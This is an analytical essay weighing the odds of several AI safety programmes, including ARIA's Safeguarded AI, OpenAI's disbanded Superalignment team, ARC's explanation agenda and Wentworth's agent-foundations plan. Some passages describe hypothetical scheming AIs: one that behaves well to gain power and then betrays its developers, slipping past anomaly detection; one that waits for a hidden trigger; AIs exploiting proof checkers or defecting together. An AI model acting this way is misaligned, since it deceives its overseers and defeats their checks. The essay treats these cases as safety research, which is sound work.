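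In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's main machine-learning phase. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the skills the programme had meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary commercial models. With applications about to close, he told colleagues he would more likely than not select no team, and the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

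This was a sensible use of money, since the phase would have paid for progress that was coming anyway. But the rapid progress that made the phase unnecessary also left less time for everything else. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency then dropped its planned call for applications in physical systems and moved to cybersecurity. The agency had originally supposed that the most dangerous AI might never become openly available, but wrote that events had proved this false. It has since given £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

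Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced davidad as director in spring 2026, and he became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents this as normal rotation after almost three years, so the change alone is weak evidence that he lost faith in the work.

The new thesis, version 2.0, appeared in May 2026. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that £18 million meant for machine learning went to the tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The aims changed accordingly:

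| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers | Make critical systems more resilient by making formal proof faster and cheaper |
| Machine learning | Pay one British organisation to adapt frontier models | Use the models that companies release |
| First applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials | Secure software and hardware |
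| Role of other countries | Rivals agree to use advanced AI only with guarantees | The work is useful without such an agreement |
| Success by the programme's end | Guaranteed AI beats existing methods in at least one field | Convincing demonstrations and an open-source toolkit |

The second version is much more likely to succeed, largely because its goals are less ambitious. If someone now gave the programme a 70% chance of success, that would be almost no evidence about whether the 2022 plan to end the period of acute danger would succeed.

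The new version also has a new premise. Davidad designed the original to work with AI that nobody could trust. Ammann still doesn't want to trust AI blindly, but accepts that the benefits depend on how aligned and reliable it is. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

### Why davidad's p(doom) fell while his plan lost its premise

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the overall probability of an AI catastrophe. In The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening*, davidad said that his had been "in the 70s" in 2022 and was now below 5%. That drop alone doesn't show that his programme has gone well.

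In the same interview he said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed international coordination, which he no longer thought feasible. In 2022 he had expected the research to take five to ten years, while Connor Leahy, another AI safety advocate, had told him it would take 30 to 60. Davidad now considers his own range, 2027 to 2032, too late to stop a dangerous superintelligence. For that, he said, "it would need to have been ready now".

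Someone's p(doom) can fall even as they lose confidence in a programme, because the programme is only one of the things that affect the danger. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave a programme a 20% chance of success, and put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it succeeded and 85% if it failed. Their p(doom) would be 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.85, or 70%. If by 2026 they gave the programme a 1% chance but thought the risk was only 4% even if it failed, their p(doom) would be about 4%.

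In davidad's case, the falling risk helped weaken the plan. He argued that if everyone believed AI carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, they would easily agree not to build it. But as ordinary alignment methods improved, each side became less afraid of its own AI and more afraid that the other would cheat. Similarly, in his 2024 model, if the chance of an accident from unrestricted AI is low enough, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. He also blamed a Chinese effort, reported in late 2025, to end the country's dependence on the Dutch company ASML for advanced chipmaking machines, because it gave China's leaders a reason to think they could win a race.

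He still thinks the technology could work if the world gave it time. He would keep a superintelligence in a secure container and ask it only for answers it could prove were uniquely best, which would leave it no room to hide anything harmful. To get a safe design for a face mask, for instance, people might have to rank 50 criteria as tiebreakers. He estimates that tasks suited to this approach generate 5 to 12% of GDP, roughly the economic share his 2024 thesis required, although the two measures aren't quite the same. By his own account, then, the political condition failed while the technical hypotheses survived. Soares had thought the reverse was more likely.

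He is optimistic for other reasons. Since 2025 he has found newer language models increasingly wise in conversation, and he thinks training them to be good in one respect tends to make them good in others. He expects many aligned AIs to form a coalition that holds rogue ones in check. This argument also depends on premises. When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised the possibility that AIs might betray their users once in a thousand long tasks, davidad replied that 20 AIs working together would never produce a majority for betrayal.

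That is true if they fail independently. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting on a given day, the chance that at least 11 of the 20 defect that day is about 2 in 10^28. If they share a flaw that makes them all defect at once, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. To address this, Davidad would vary the models and their instructions, so his low figure depends on how different this really makes them.

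The figure also excludes two outcomes that many people might assume it covers. He gives a separate 20 to 30% chance to a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power, and considers it certain that biological humans will gradually lose power to AI, which he doesn't think is necessarily bad. Someone who counted either as doom could share all his expectations and report a far higher p(doom). He also said his conviction shouldn't change listeners' minds, because it came from personal experience with the models that he cannot pass on.

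### Other proponents of guaranteed safe AI

Davidad gave no odds for the programme in that interview or in the 2024 thesis. Four other prominent supporters of the approach, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell, do not appear to have published any either. Some of them have spoken about the overall danger of AI, but davidad's case shows that such statements are no substitute for an estimate of whether a particular programme will work.

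In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". This implies that other approaches will fail, but it is consistent with provably safe systems having either a 90% or a 1% chance of success.

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who became the ARIA programme's scientific director, has a related proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high. An estimate is easier to obtain than a proof but gives weaker assurance. Bengio gives no odds of success, but the proposal depends on researchers being able to train a very capable predictor that doesn't acquire goals, and on the predictor's estimates staying accurate when a clever agent is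 looking for their weak points.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, a process they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports further computer checks that confirmed both the original proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

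This is good news for one part of davidad's plan, since he had always intended for an untrusted AI to search for proofs and a small, trusted program to check them. The Riemann proof shows that this division of labour can work on a problem mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859, and people can accept the result without trusting Claude. Those who doubted that AI could ever find proofs long or difficult enough for guaranteed safety should now doubt it less.

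But the Riemann hypothesis is a short statement whose meaning mathematicians have long agreed on. A safety theorem depends on a world model and a specification, and people have to get both right. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a robot working in a room with a chemistry experiment. If the model leaves out the relevant chemistry, the room could explode even though Lean has accepted the proof that the robot is safe.

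Better provers may make mistakes of this kind more dangerous. Davidad warned in the interview that more capable systems will probably find ways to exploit a proof checker or to prove a subtly wrong statement. Ammann similarly says that as AI takes over the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully.

A proof may also not exist. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, but the claim that a particular AI will keep a power grid stable may be false, or true but impractical to prove directly. Ammann hopes that AI can find certificates for such cases. These are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and their existence implies that the property holds.

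Cybersecurity suits the method better because programs run in an environment that people built to exact rules. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter with a crew aboard. That supports the narrower aims of 2026. The 2022 plan also depends on getting the world model right and persuading rival powers to wait for it, so even if the proofs were certain, its odds of success would be no higher than the odds of either.

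### OpenAI's four-year target

OpenAI set a much firmer deadline in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and using it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The company said it was optimistic but that success wasn't guaranteed, and it gave no probability.

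Kolly and Segerie had thought OpenAI's general approach might be more realistic than davidad's, because an AI that helps with alignment research seemed easier to build than a model of the world. But OpenAI's plan was harder to check. When Yudkowsky asked how Leike would know if it was failing, Leike said he would watch the pace of AI development, the alignment of the next GPT model, and progress on parts of the research, but he didn't name a result that would count as failure.

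In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, and soon joined Anthropic. The four years end in July 2027, but the team that set the target has been gone for most of that time. Anyone estimating the plan's odds in 2023 needed to allow for the chance that OpenAI would not keep the team for four years, a risk the plan's technical steps did not include.

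## Taking a figure apart: the Alignment Research Center's 10%

Unlike Davidad, who published premises without odds, Paul Christiano has given rough odds for both ARC's programme and its main premises, so people can check whether his figures are consistent. Christiano, who founded ARC and later ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, returned as ARC's executive director in August 2026. While recruiting staff that month, he said ARC had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. He also estimated that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%.

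So a programme with a 1-in-10 chance of success has only a 1-in-250 chance of preventing a takeover. A funder who had heard only the first figure would probably overestimate the programme's likely effect.

### What counts as success

Christiano's success event has three parts:

1. ARC's methods find explanations for the behaviour of trained neural networks automatically and efficiently.
2. The methods also work on networks trained on real-world data, which requires separating facts about the world from facts about how the network computes.
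3. The explanations yield accurate estimates of a network's behaviour, even for questions that nobody could settle by running the network on random inputs.

ARC has to do all this before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If AI systems developed the same methods by themselves a month later, that would not count as success. The 10% also does not account for whether AI companies would adopt the methods.

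Christiano separately gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will "break down" before AI is broadly superhuman. By this he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He sees ARC's approach as the most promising single backup plan for that case, but his 10% does not assume that existing methods will break down.

The 20–30% is close to his overall probability of an AI takeover, but he calls the match a bit of a coincidence. Developers could apply workable methods badly and lose control anyway. If the methods did break down, people might still find new ones or agree not to build the dangerous systems.

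### From an explanation to a better loss function

Developers train a network by adjusting it to reduce its loss, a score for how badly it performs. An ordinary loss depends only on how the network behaves during training, so it cannot distinguish an aligned network from one that merely behaves well in training.

ARC wants a loss that distinguishes them. A program would first find a mechanistic explanation of why the network does well in training. The explanation could be as large as the network itself, and no person would need to understand it. A second program, the estimator, would use this explanation to predict what the network will do on inputs it was not trained on. Developers would then add those predictions to the loss, so that training penalised the network for what it would do in situations that had not yet come up.

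Christiano illustrates the middle step with a chess-playing network that sometimes chooses to play badly. The network's effort is part of what explains its wins, so the estimated chance of winning would fall in games where it wasn't trying, even though the estimator would never report the lack of effort itself. Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model begins an attempt to take over. That works only if investigators would notice, and Christiano concedes that it is "far from bulletproof".

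Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, described in June 2026 what the plan needs and how far each part had got:

| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that predict behaviour from a network's weights | Beat random sampling on some untrained networks |
| Tools that record structure as training adds it | Many half-formed ideas, and no non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
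| A way to handle real-world data | A set of well-defined questions that ARC has barely started on |
| A definition of the behaviour to aim for | The most neglected part, by Winer's account |
| Detection of good results reached for bad reasons (optional) | Nobody at ARC seems able to spell out how it would work |

The fourth ingredient matters because perfectly predicting what a network will do does not settle what people should want it to do. Winer suspects that if the other tools work at all, ARC could use them to train a model that defers to its user's later judgement, but doesn't expect to test this for years.

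ARC's programme is similar to the ambitious interpretability that Leo Gao defends, and Christiano thinks people should analyse the two in the same way. He considers ARC's version "significantly more likely to pan out", though he admits he is biased. If he gives ARC 10%, he presumably gives ambitious interpretability less, but he has not published a figure for it or defined what its success would mean.

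### The two bets

Christiano says the plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one side of the table, physicists expect to find a reason, and in essentially every such case they eventually have. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a version of this belief the no-coincidence principle. People can measure how often a large language model solves a type of maths problem, but nobody can yet explain that rate by deriving it from the model's weights. ARC hypothesises that such a model differs from the billiard table only in being far more complex. Christiano thinks this is very likely true.

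The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians find patterns by hand and have usually managed to explain them by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, finds much more complex behaviour, and ARC hopes a similar search can find the explanations. Christiano calls this bet much riskier and puts its probability below 50%.

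One reason to doubt it is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. To get around this, ARC proposes to watch the network throughout training and build up the explanation as the structure forms. The plan therefore depends on access to training from the start, and a company still refining an old model might have to train a new one from scratch.

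### What the two bets leave for everything else

Christiano described how likely the two bets were in words, so any calculation has to assume numbers. Suppose the first has a 0.9 chance of being right, and the second has a 0.4 chance if the first is right. The chance that both are right is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. For the overall chance of success to be 0.10, everything else needs a chance of 0.10 / 0.36, or about 0.28. That includes extending the methods to real-world data, making the estimates accurate enough and finishing in time.

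If ARC had an even chance of finishing in time, the remaining technical steps would need a combined chance of about 0.56 to give the overall 0.28. That seems high for work ARC has barely started, though less so assuming both bets have paid off.

The answer also depends heavily on the numbers chosen. "Less than even" could mean 0.49 or 0.2. If the two bets have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.49, everything else needs a probability of only 0.21 to reach 10%, while with 0.8 and 0.2 it needs 0.63. The calculation therefore can't show that 10% is correct, but it does show what someone has to believe to accept it. It also shows that nobody who thinks the second bet is less than even can consistently give ARC a better than even chance of success.

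The same method connects the 10% to the reduction in takeover risk. A fall from 20% to 19.6% is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. If that reduction came entirely from ARC achieving its main goals, then

0.10 × (share of the risk that success removes) × (counterfactual share) = 0.02.

The last two factors multiply to at most 0.2, because Christiano's 2% also includes "other smaller paths to impact". For example, success might remove half the risk, with a 40% chance that nobody else would have done the work in time, or 80% of the risk, with a 25% chance. Christiano said only that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that ARC's working on it now "significantly increases" the chance of success, which is compatible with either pair of numbers.

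His 20–30% estimate helps explain why success would not remove all the risk. Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and a takeover follows 50% of the time if they do and 10% if they don't. The total risk is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20, or 20%. Methods breaking down account for 12.5 percentage points of that, and developers applying workable methods badly account for the other 7.5. If ARC's success removed 80% of the first part and none of the second, the risk would fall from 20% to 10%. With a 10% chance of success and a counterfactual share of 40%, the expected fall is 10 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.4 percentage points, which matches Christiano's example.

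"A couple percent" is easy to misread as two percentage points, five times the reduction he described. With a 10% chance of success, a two-point reduction would require that success remove the entire 20% risk and that only ARC could have done it, unless the smaller paths contributed a great deal.

### Linked premises and too many steps

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier premises hold. People often estimate each premise separately and multiply the results as if the premises were independent.

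David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives a good example of the danger in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025). In his example, an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, about 8 prompts in a trillion will have all three. But an extremely unkind prompt may well be untrue and unnecessary too. If the three always occur together, 2 prompts in 10,000 will have them all, which is 25 million times as many.

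Christiano's second bet can hardly be right unless the first is, at least for neural networks, because people can find good explanations only if those explanations exist. The 0.4 used above was the chance that the second bet is right given that the first is. If Christiano's "less than even" was instead his overall chance for the second bet, it already includes the risk that the first is wrong, and multiplying by 0.9 counts that risk twice. The error would be small here because the first bet is so likely to be right, but it can be large elsewhere.

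ARC thinks that if it fails, it will probably fail even at explaining networks in tidy settings such as a Python interpreter, where every rule is known. Suppose someone gives ARC a 0.36 chance of succeeding in tidy settings and, without knowing whether it will, a 0.3 chance of handling real-world data. Multiplying these gives a 0.11 chance of both, which assumes the two are independent. If most of the ways to fail on real data are also ways to fail in tidy settings, the chance of handling real data after succeeding in tidy ones might be 0.8, so the chance of both would be 0.29.

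Links can also make things worse, as they would for davidad's coalition of AIs if its members shared a flaw. Christiano expects many of today's alignment methods to fail together. For example, methods that try to shape what a model learns may all fail if capable models pursue reward however developers train them.

Another mistake is to split a claim into so many steps that multiplying their probabilities has to give a tiny number. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known case from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won, and although one upset can't prove that 2% was wrong, the method was poor, because a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start and should have better than even odds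 at the fifth.

Someone could do the same to ARC with Winer's table. Multiplying five ingredients at 50% each gives about 3%. Splitting each ingredient into two steps, still at 50%, gives 0.1%, although nothing about ARC has changed. To keep the total at 3%, each of the smaller steps would need a chance of about 71%. If a critic splits the plan into 20 steps, each needs an 89% chance for the plan to reach 10% overall, and few people would give any step in unfinished research a chance that high. The table also includes an optional ingredient, which should be left out of the multiplication.

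It also helps to estimate the total directly. If that estimate is far from the product of the factors, that is a sign that one of them is wrong. Christiano seems to have started with an overall judgement, since he never published a set of factors that multiply to 10%.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he recalls that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. His own figure was about 0%. To its credit, ARC publicised his posts on its blog.

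He doubted the first bet, though he thought it at least somewhat plausible. When ARC's researchers looked for simple explanations of famous mathematical claims, they usually found one, but the Hadamard conjecture was an exception. The conjecture is that, for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, yet ARC could find no simple reason why. ARC was therefore committed to the view that the conjecture was false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed.

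Matolcsi's greatest worry was what ARC calls empirical regularities. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. The full reason lies in American history, which no analysis of the model could recover, so ARC has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if ARC could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" in this way, its explanations would miss the deception they are meant to expose. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities ARC could accept as brute facts.

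Even with a line, the search for explanations might waste its effort. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never explain the model's motives.

Matolcsi also doubted that ARC could use the explanations once it had them. One proposed use builds on a thought experiment in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, where an AI predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The cameras might show the diamond because it is still there or because someone has tampered with them. ARC hoped to learn the usual explanation for a reassuring picture and raise an alarm whenever the explanation changed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi objects that harmless novelties, such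 as a robber's unfamiliar drill, would cause false alarms. But a scheming AI might escape notice, because it would have always behaved well to gain power and would betray its developers for the same reason.

The other use is to estimate the chance of a catastrophe too rare to appear in tests. Here he describes an AI that plans to behave until it sees the prime factors of an enormous number, which nobody can yet compute. Test inputs that people could construct now would almost certainly not contain those factors, so any sign of the danger would be too small to distinguish from error in the estimate. ARC's one practical method for such estimates had also performed worse than an existing form of sampling.

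All this worried him less than the fact that nobody knew what the algorithms would look like. He compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York.

One ARC researcher replied that the best argument for the work was the intermediate goal of a theory of explanation good enough to apply to neural networks. Such a theory, the researcher said, would probably be useful for something. After more discussion, the researcher conceded that ARC could not avoid empirical regularities in any realistic application.

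A longer reply in 2026, apparently from Christiano, shows how much the plan had changed. ARC no longer accepts any fact about pure computation without an explanation. It intends to explain, for instance, why losing its queen makes a chess program so much less likely to win. Only facts about outside data can go unexplained, and ARC will prefer the simplest set that accounts for the model's performance. A search for simple facts could choose "Obama follows Barack" but would not choose "This model always behaves well", because that is about as complicated as the model itself.

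ARC also no longer has to decide which details to explain. It wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. It leaves random detail to the estimator, which becomes more accurate the longer it runs.

This is a good answer to the question of where to draw the line. But by the reply's own account, the changes make the agenda look "a lot more ambitious", and they move the difficulty to an earlier step that ARC has not been shown to be able to take. Anyone who lowered their estimate of the chance of handling real-world data because of Matolcsi's objections should now raise it, and perhaps lower their estimate of the chance of finding explanations at all. The reply does not address his complaint about false alarms, and Winer's account suggests that ARC has set that application aside.

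Matolcsi wrote that if he raised his 0% estimate for fear of being overconfident, the stakes were so high that he would have to go back and work at ARC, so he had "no choice" but to go with his inside view. This reason for disliking a higher number isn't evidence against it. His 0% is best read as "too small to act on", which could mean anything from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

ARC does not appear to have published odds for ELK when it worked on the problem under that name, from 2021 to 2023. The closest thing to an earlier estimate is the 10–20% that Matolcsi remembers. Christiano's 10% is at the bottom of that range, but this is only weak evidence that ARC has lost confidence. Its staff may have meant something different by success at the time, and the plan has changed since.

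### The tests ARC has set itself

Since 2025 ARC has organised its work around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. With N inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that, for any type of network, a mechanistic estimator should be at least as accurate in about the same computing time, if it has a suitable explanation that is roughly no larger than the network. ARC requires this accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

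A "mechanistic" estimate never relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling suggests that it always does, but a mechanistic estimate would need a reason based on the network's structure to support that conclusion. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so there is some room to disagree about whether a given method qualifies.

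Matching sampling would not be very useful alone, but ARC expects a method that matches it everywhere to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to measure the combined risk. An estimator that took the three conditions into account could measure each one's probability separately and multiply the results, which would take about three million runs.

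The basic principle is only that suitable explanations exist, much like Christiano's first bet. A stronger version, corresponding to his second bet, is that for any training process there is a way to find the explanation at a cost similar to that of the training. A developer might then pay about twice as much to train and explain a model as to train it alone.

Most of the evidence so far comes from untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic networks whose units are arranged in layers. It estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them, and outperforms sampling when the networks are wide. The method passes statistical summaries from one layer to the next and breaks down as the number of layers grows.

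ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd made this weakness the subject of a public contest. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that entrants receive a network's random weights and must estimate the average activity of its units within a fixed computing budget. They can use any method, including sampling, but ARC said it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

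In the warm-up round, the networks had 8 layers and the leading entries built on ARC's own method. ARC then raised the number of layers to 32, expecting this to reward deeper mechanistic analysis. Instead, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

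The first phase lasted only six weeks, so it doesn't show that a better mechanistic method is impossible. The result still counts against ARC, which had predicted the opposite. The change of shape makes the second phase a weaker test of the problem on which ARC's method had failed. A participant understood that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

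Success on random networks would complete only the first ingredient in Winer's table. A harder test is AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. In August Christiano said ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". Matolcsi had written that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if one method explained several networks trained on different tasks of this kind. A proponent at 10% and a critic at 0% therefore agree on an experiment whose result should bring their estimates closer together.

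Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. An early answer would limit the effort spent on a failed plan. His 10% estimate should also change as the results come in. For example, if ARC had a 50% chance of learning by August 2027 that the plan doesn't work, his estimate would have to rise to about 20% if it didn't learn this, since 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. If a year passes without a clear failure and he still says 10%, either he thought the tests were less likely to reveal failure than he suggested, or something else has made him more pessimistic.

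One possible factor is the deadline. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November after Christiano had joined OpenAI's board, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless developers slow down. Such a system would probably also make ARC's researchers obsolete. If ARC has almost no chance of finishing that soon, its chance of success in the other two-thirds of cases must be about 15% to give 10% overall.

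## Testing a figure against the record and the deadline: Wentworth's "The Plan"

John Wentworth's estimate was at least five times as high as Christiano's. In *The Plan*, published in 2021, Wentworth gave his agent foundations programme "better than a 50/50 chance" of working before AGI killed everyone. His median forecast put AGI 10 to 15 years away.

Readers who cannot follow the mathematics can still check an estimate like this against what similar work has achieved so far and how many years are left. Wentworth makes this easier than most proponents do, because he has published an update at the end of every year since.

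Under his plan, researchers would first clear up their basic confusions about agency, such as whether a bacterium has goals, what it means for one agent to try to help another, and how to tell whether a trained network contains any agents. They would then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. Wentworth thought that until the first step was done, engineers could keep scoring better on their measures of alignment without getting any closer to achieving it, just as nobody could reach the Moon by building gliders with a longer range.

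Wentworth allowed 18 to 24 months to turn whatever researchers understood by then into a working system. It is less clear whether his 50% also covered adoption of the solution. One commenter pointed out that whoever built the first AGI might not have heard of it, or might not be persuaded by it.

### Why Wentworth expected faster progress than MIRI's

MIRI had worked on agent foundations for years and made slow progress. Wentworth expected to do better, first because MIRI had mostly asked different questions. It wanted to design an AI with certain useful properties, while he wanted to understand agents of every kind, including bacteria, cats and markets. In its work on "tiling" agents, for example, MIRI studied how an agent could build a successor it trusted, and modelled both as systems that prove theorems about each other. Wentworth saw the same problem as a starting point for a theory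 of evolution, for which nobody would choose theorem provers as a model. He expected the general theory to be easier to find because biology and economics provide plenty of agents to check it against.

He also thought abstraction was the right place to start. The molecules in a box of gas collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their motion soon grows until almost nothing about their starting arrangement helps predict what comes next. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful, so a human and a superintelligence would summarise the gas in the same way. If most useful concepts are "natural abstractions" like these, an AI's concepts should largely match ours, and a tool that measured them could show whether a model had a concept of human values. Wentworth compared this tool to the thermometer, which made it possible to study heat properly.

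His last reason was that he expected the whole field to change within about five years. Researchers did not yet agree on which questions to ask, but he thought they would soon share a set of tools and a roadmap, and that progress would then speed up. This is the only reason he gave a date for, and he called it "crucial" and "load-bearing". He based it on a rough look at the current rate of progress and a gut feeling about how close the right concepts were. He did not expect other people to find his particular routes to this change plausible yet.

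### Should MIRI's record count against the plan?

Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher who developed logical induction, replied that MIRI had been studying agency in general all along. Its researchers had used theorem-proving agents, which looked nothing like real agents, because they could prove things about them. He argued that they would have rejected such unrealistic models if they had cared about only one kind of AI.

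MIRI's lack of progress should therefore count against Wentworth's plan. Because MIRI's aims partly differed from Wentworth's, Garrabrant proposed that Wentworth update at least as much as he would if MIRI had done exactly Wentworth's research for half as long. Garrabrant did not think this was a large update, because over the previous decade MIRI had averaged only about four agent foundations researchers whose progress outsiders could judge. That is about 40 researcher-years, or 20 after halving.

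Twenty researcher-years without success should matter less if the problem was expected to take many more. Suppose someone started with a 60% chance of success, spread evenly over 100 researcher-years. After 20, 48 of the 60 percentage points would be left, alongside the original 40 points for failure, so the chance of success would be 0.48 / 0.88, or about 55%. If they had spread the same 60% over only 40 researcher-years, it would now be 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%. Garrabrant thought the problem might well get much more attention in the next decade than in the last, which favours the longer spread and so the smaller drop.

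Wentworth agreed that some vision of a general theory had guided MIRI, but said that finding one had rarely been its main aim. He doubted that anyone would learn much about a bacterium from its tiling agents. He thought logical induction probably would apply to a bacterium, but would add little to what older theorems implied. He reported that his own work had gone quickly once he aimed directly at the general theory. He can reasonably rely on this, but other people can give it much less weight, because he was judging his own progress.

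The two then found a narrower disagreement about how important it is that agents can reason about themselves. Garrabrant thought it might be central. Wentworth expected the problem to become much easier once researchers understood simpler agents, but conceded that the known impossibility results in logic and computing were good reasons to expect otherwise. He said he would have followed a path much more like MIRI's if he had thought self-reference was the main obstacle.

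Wentworth seems to have accepted Garrabrant's discount in the end. He also clarified that much of his 50% came from the chance that other people's work would play a central role, especially that of MIRI's agent foundations team. The figure was therefore closer to a forecast for the field than for his own research. When MIRI later put policy ahead of research, anyone relying on the 2021 figure had a reason to lower it, whatever Wentworth had achieved.

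### What the yearly updates report

| Year | Aim of the plan | Main progress reported | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Build an AI that learns human values | Early theory of abstraction | Better than 50% |
| 2022 | Find out which aims an AI's own concepts can express | Theory faster than expected, practice slower | Slightly higher than before |
| 2023 | Read an AI's concepts, choose a good aim and redirect the AI towards it | Natural latents | Not restated |
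| 2024 | The same, with less help from the rest of the field | Extensions of natural latents | "Definitely below 50%" |
| 2025 | The same | More on natural latents, and a search for the next idea | Not restated |

In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth explained how he had reached the original figure. He had privately expected the plan to take eight years, judging by his sense of the pace, with about three for the core concepts and five to make them work in practice. He had then allowed for unpleasant surprises and for the tendency of plans to overrun. He called the result an outside view, but it differs from the one Kahneman got by asking how similar teams had fared. Wentworth had made his own inside view more cautious, so the figure still depended on his sense of the pace.

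Wentworth was somewhat more optimistic after the first year, even though his goal of having efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022 "basically didn't happen". An attempt in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, failed, but a smaller experiment on an image-generating network worked well. He acknowledged that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice can be a sign that a theory has lost touch with reality, but he thought the gap was still too small to worry about.

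In the comments on that update, Wentworth put a 20–30% chance on AGI arriving in about five years, but at his own estimated pace the plan still needed seven. If the plan had almost no chance of success when AGI came that soon, it needed at least a 0.50 / 0.75 chance, or about two in three, when AGI came later to reach 50% overall. That is a high chance for research that had just missed its first practical target, though he thought partial results would be valuable if time ran short.

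Wentworth had also changed the plan's aim. He no longer assumed that the first superhuman AI should pursue human values directly, and thought an AI that accepts correction might be a better early target. His daily work stayed much the same. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he explains that he works on obstacles common to many plans and treats any one plan only as the most likely route. His research therefore stays useful when a plan changes, but his odds are harder to check, because the plan he gave a better than even chance in 2021 is not quite the one he is now pursuing.

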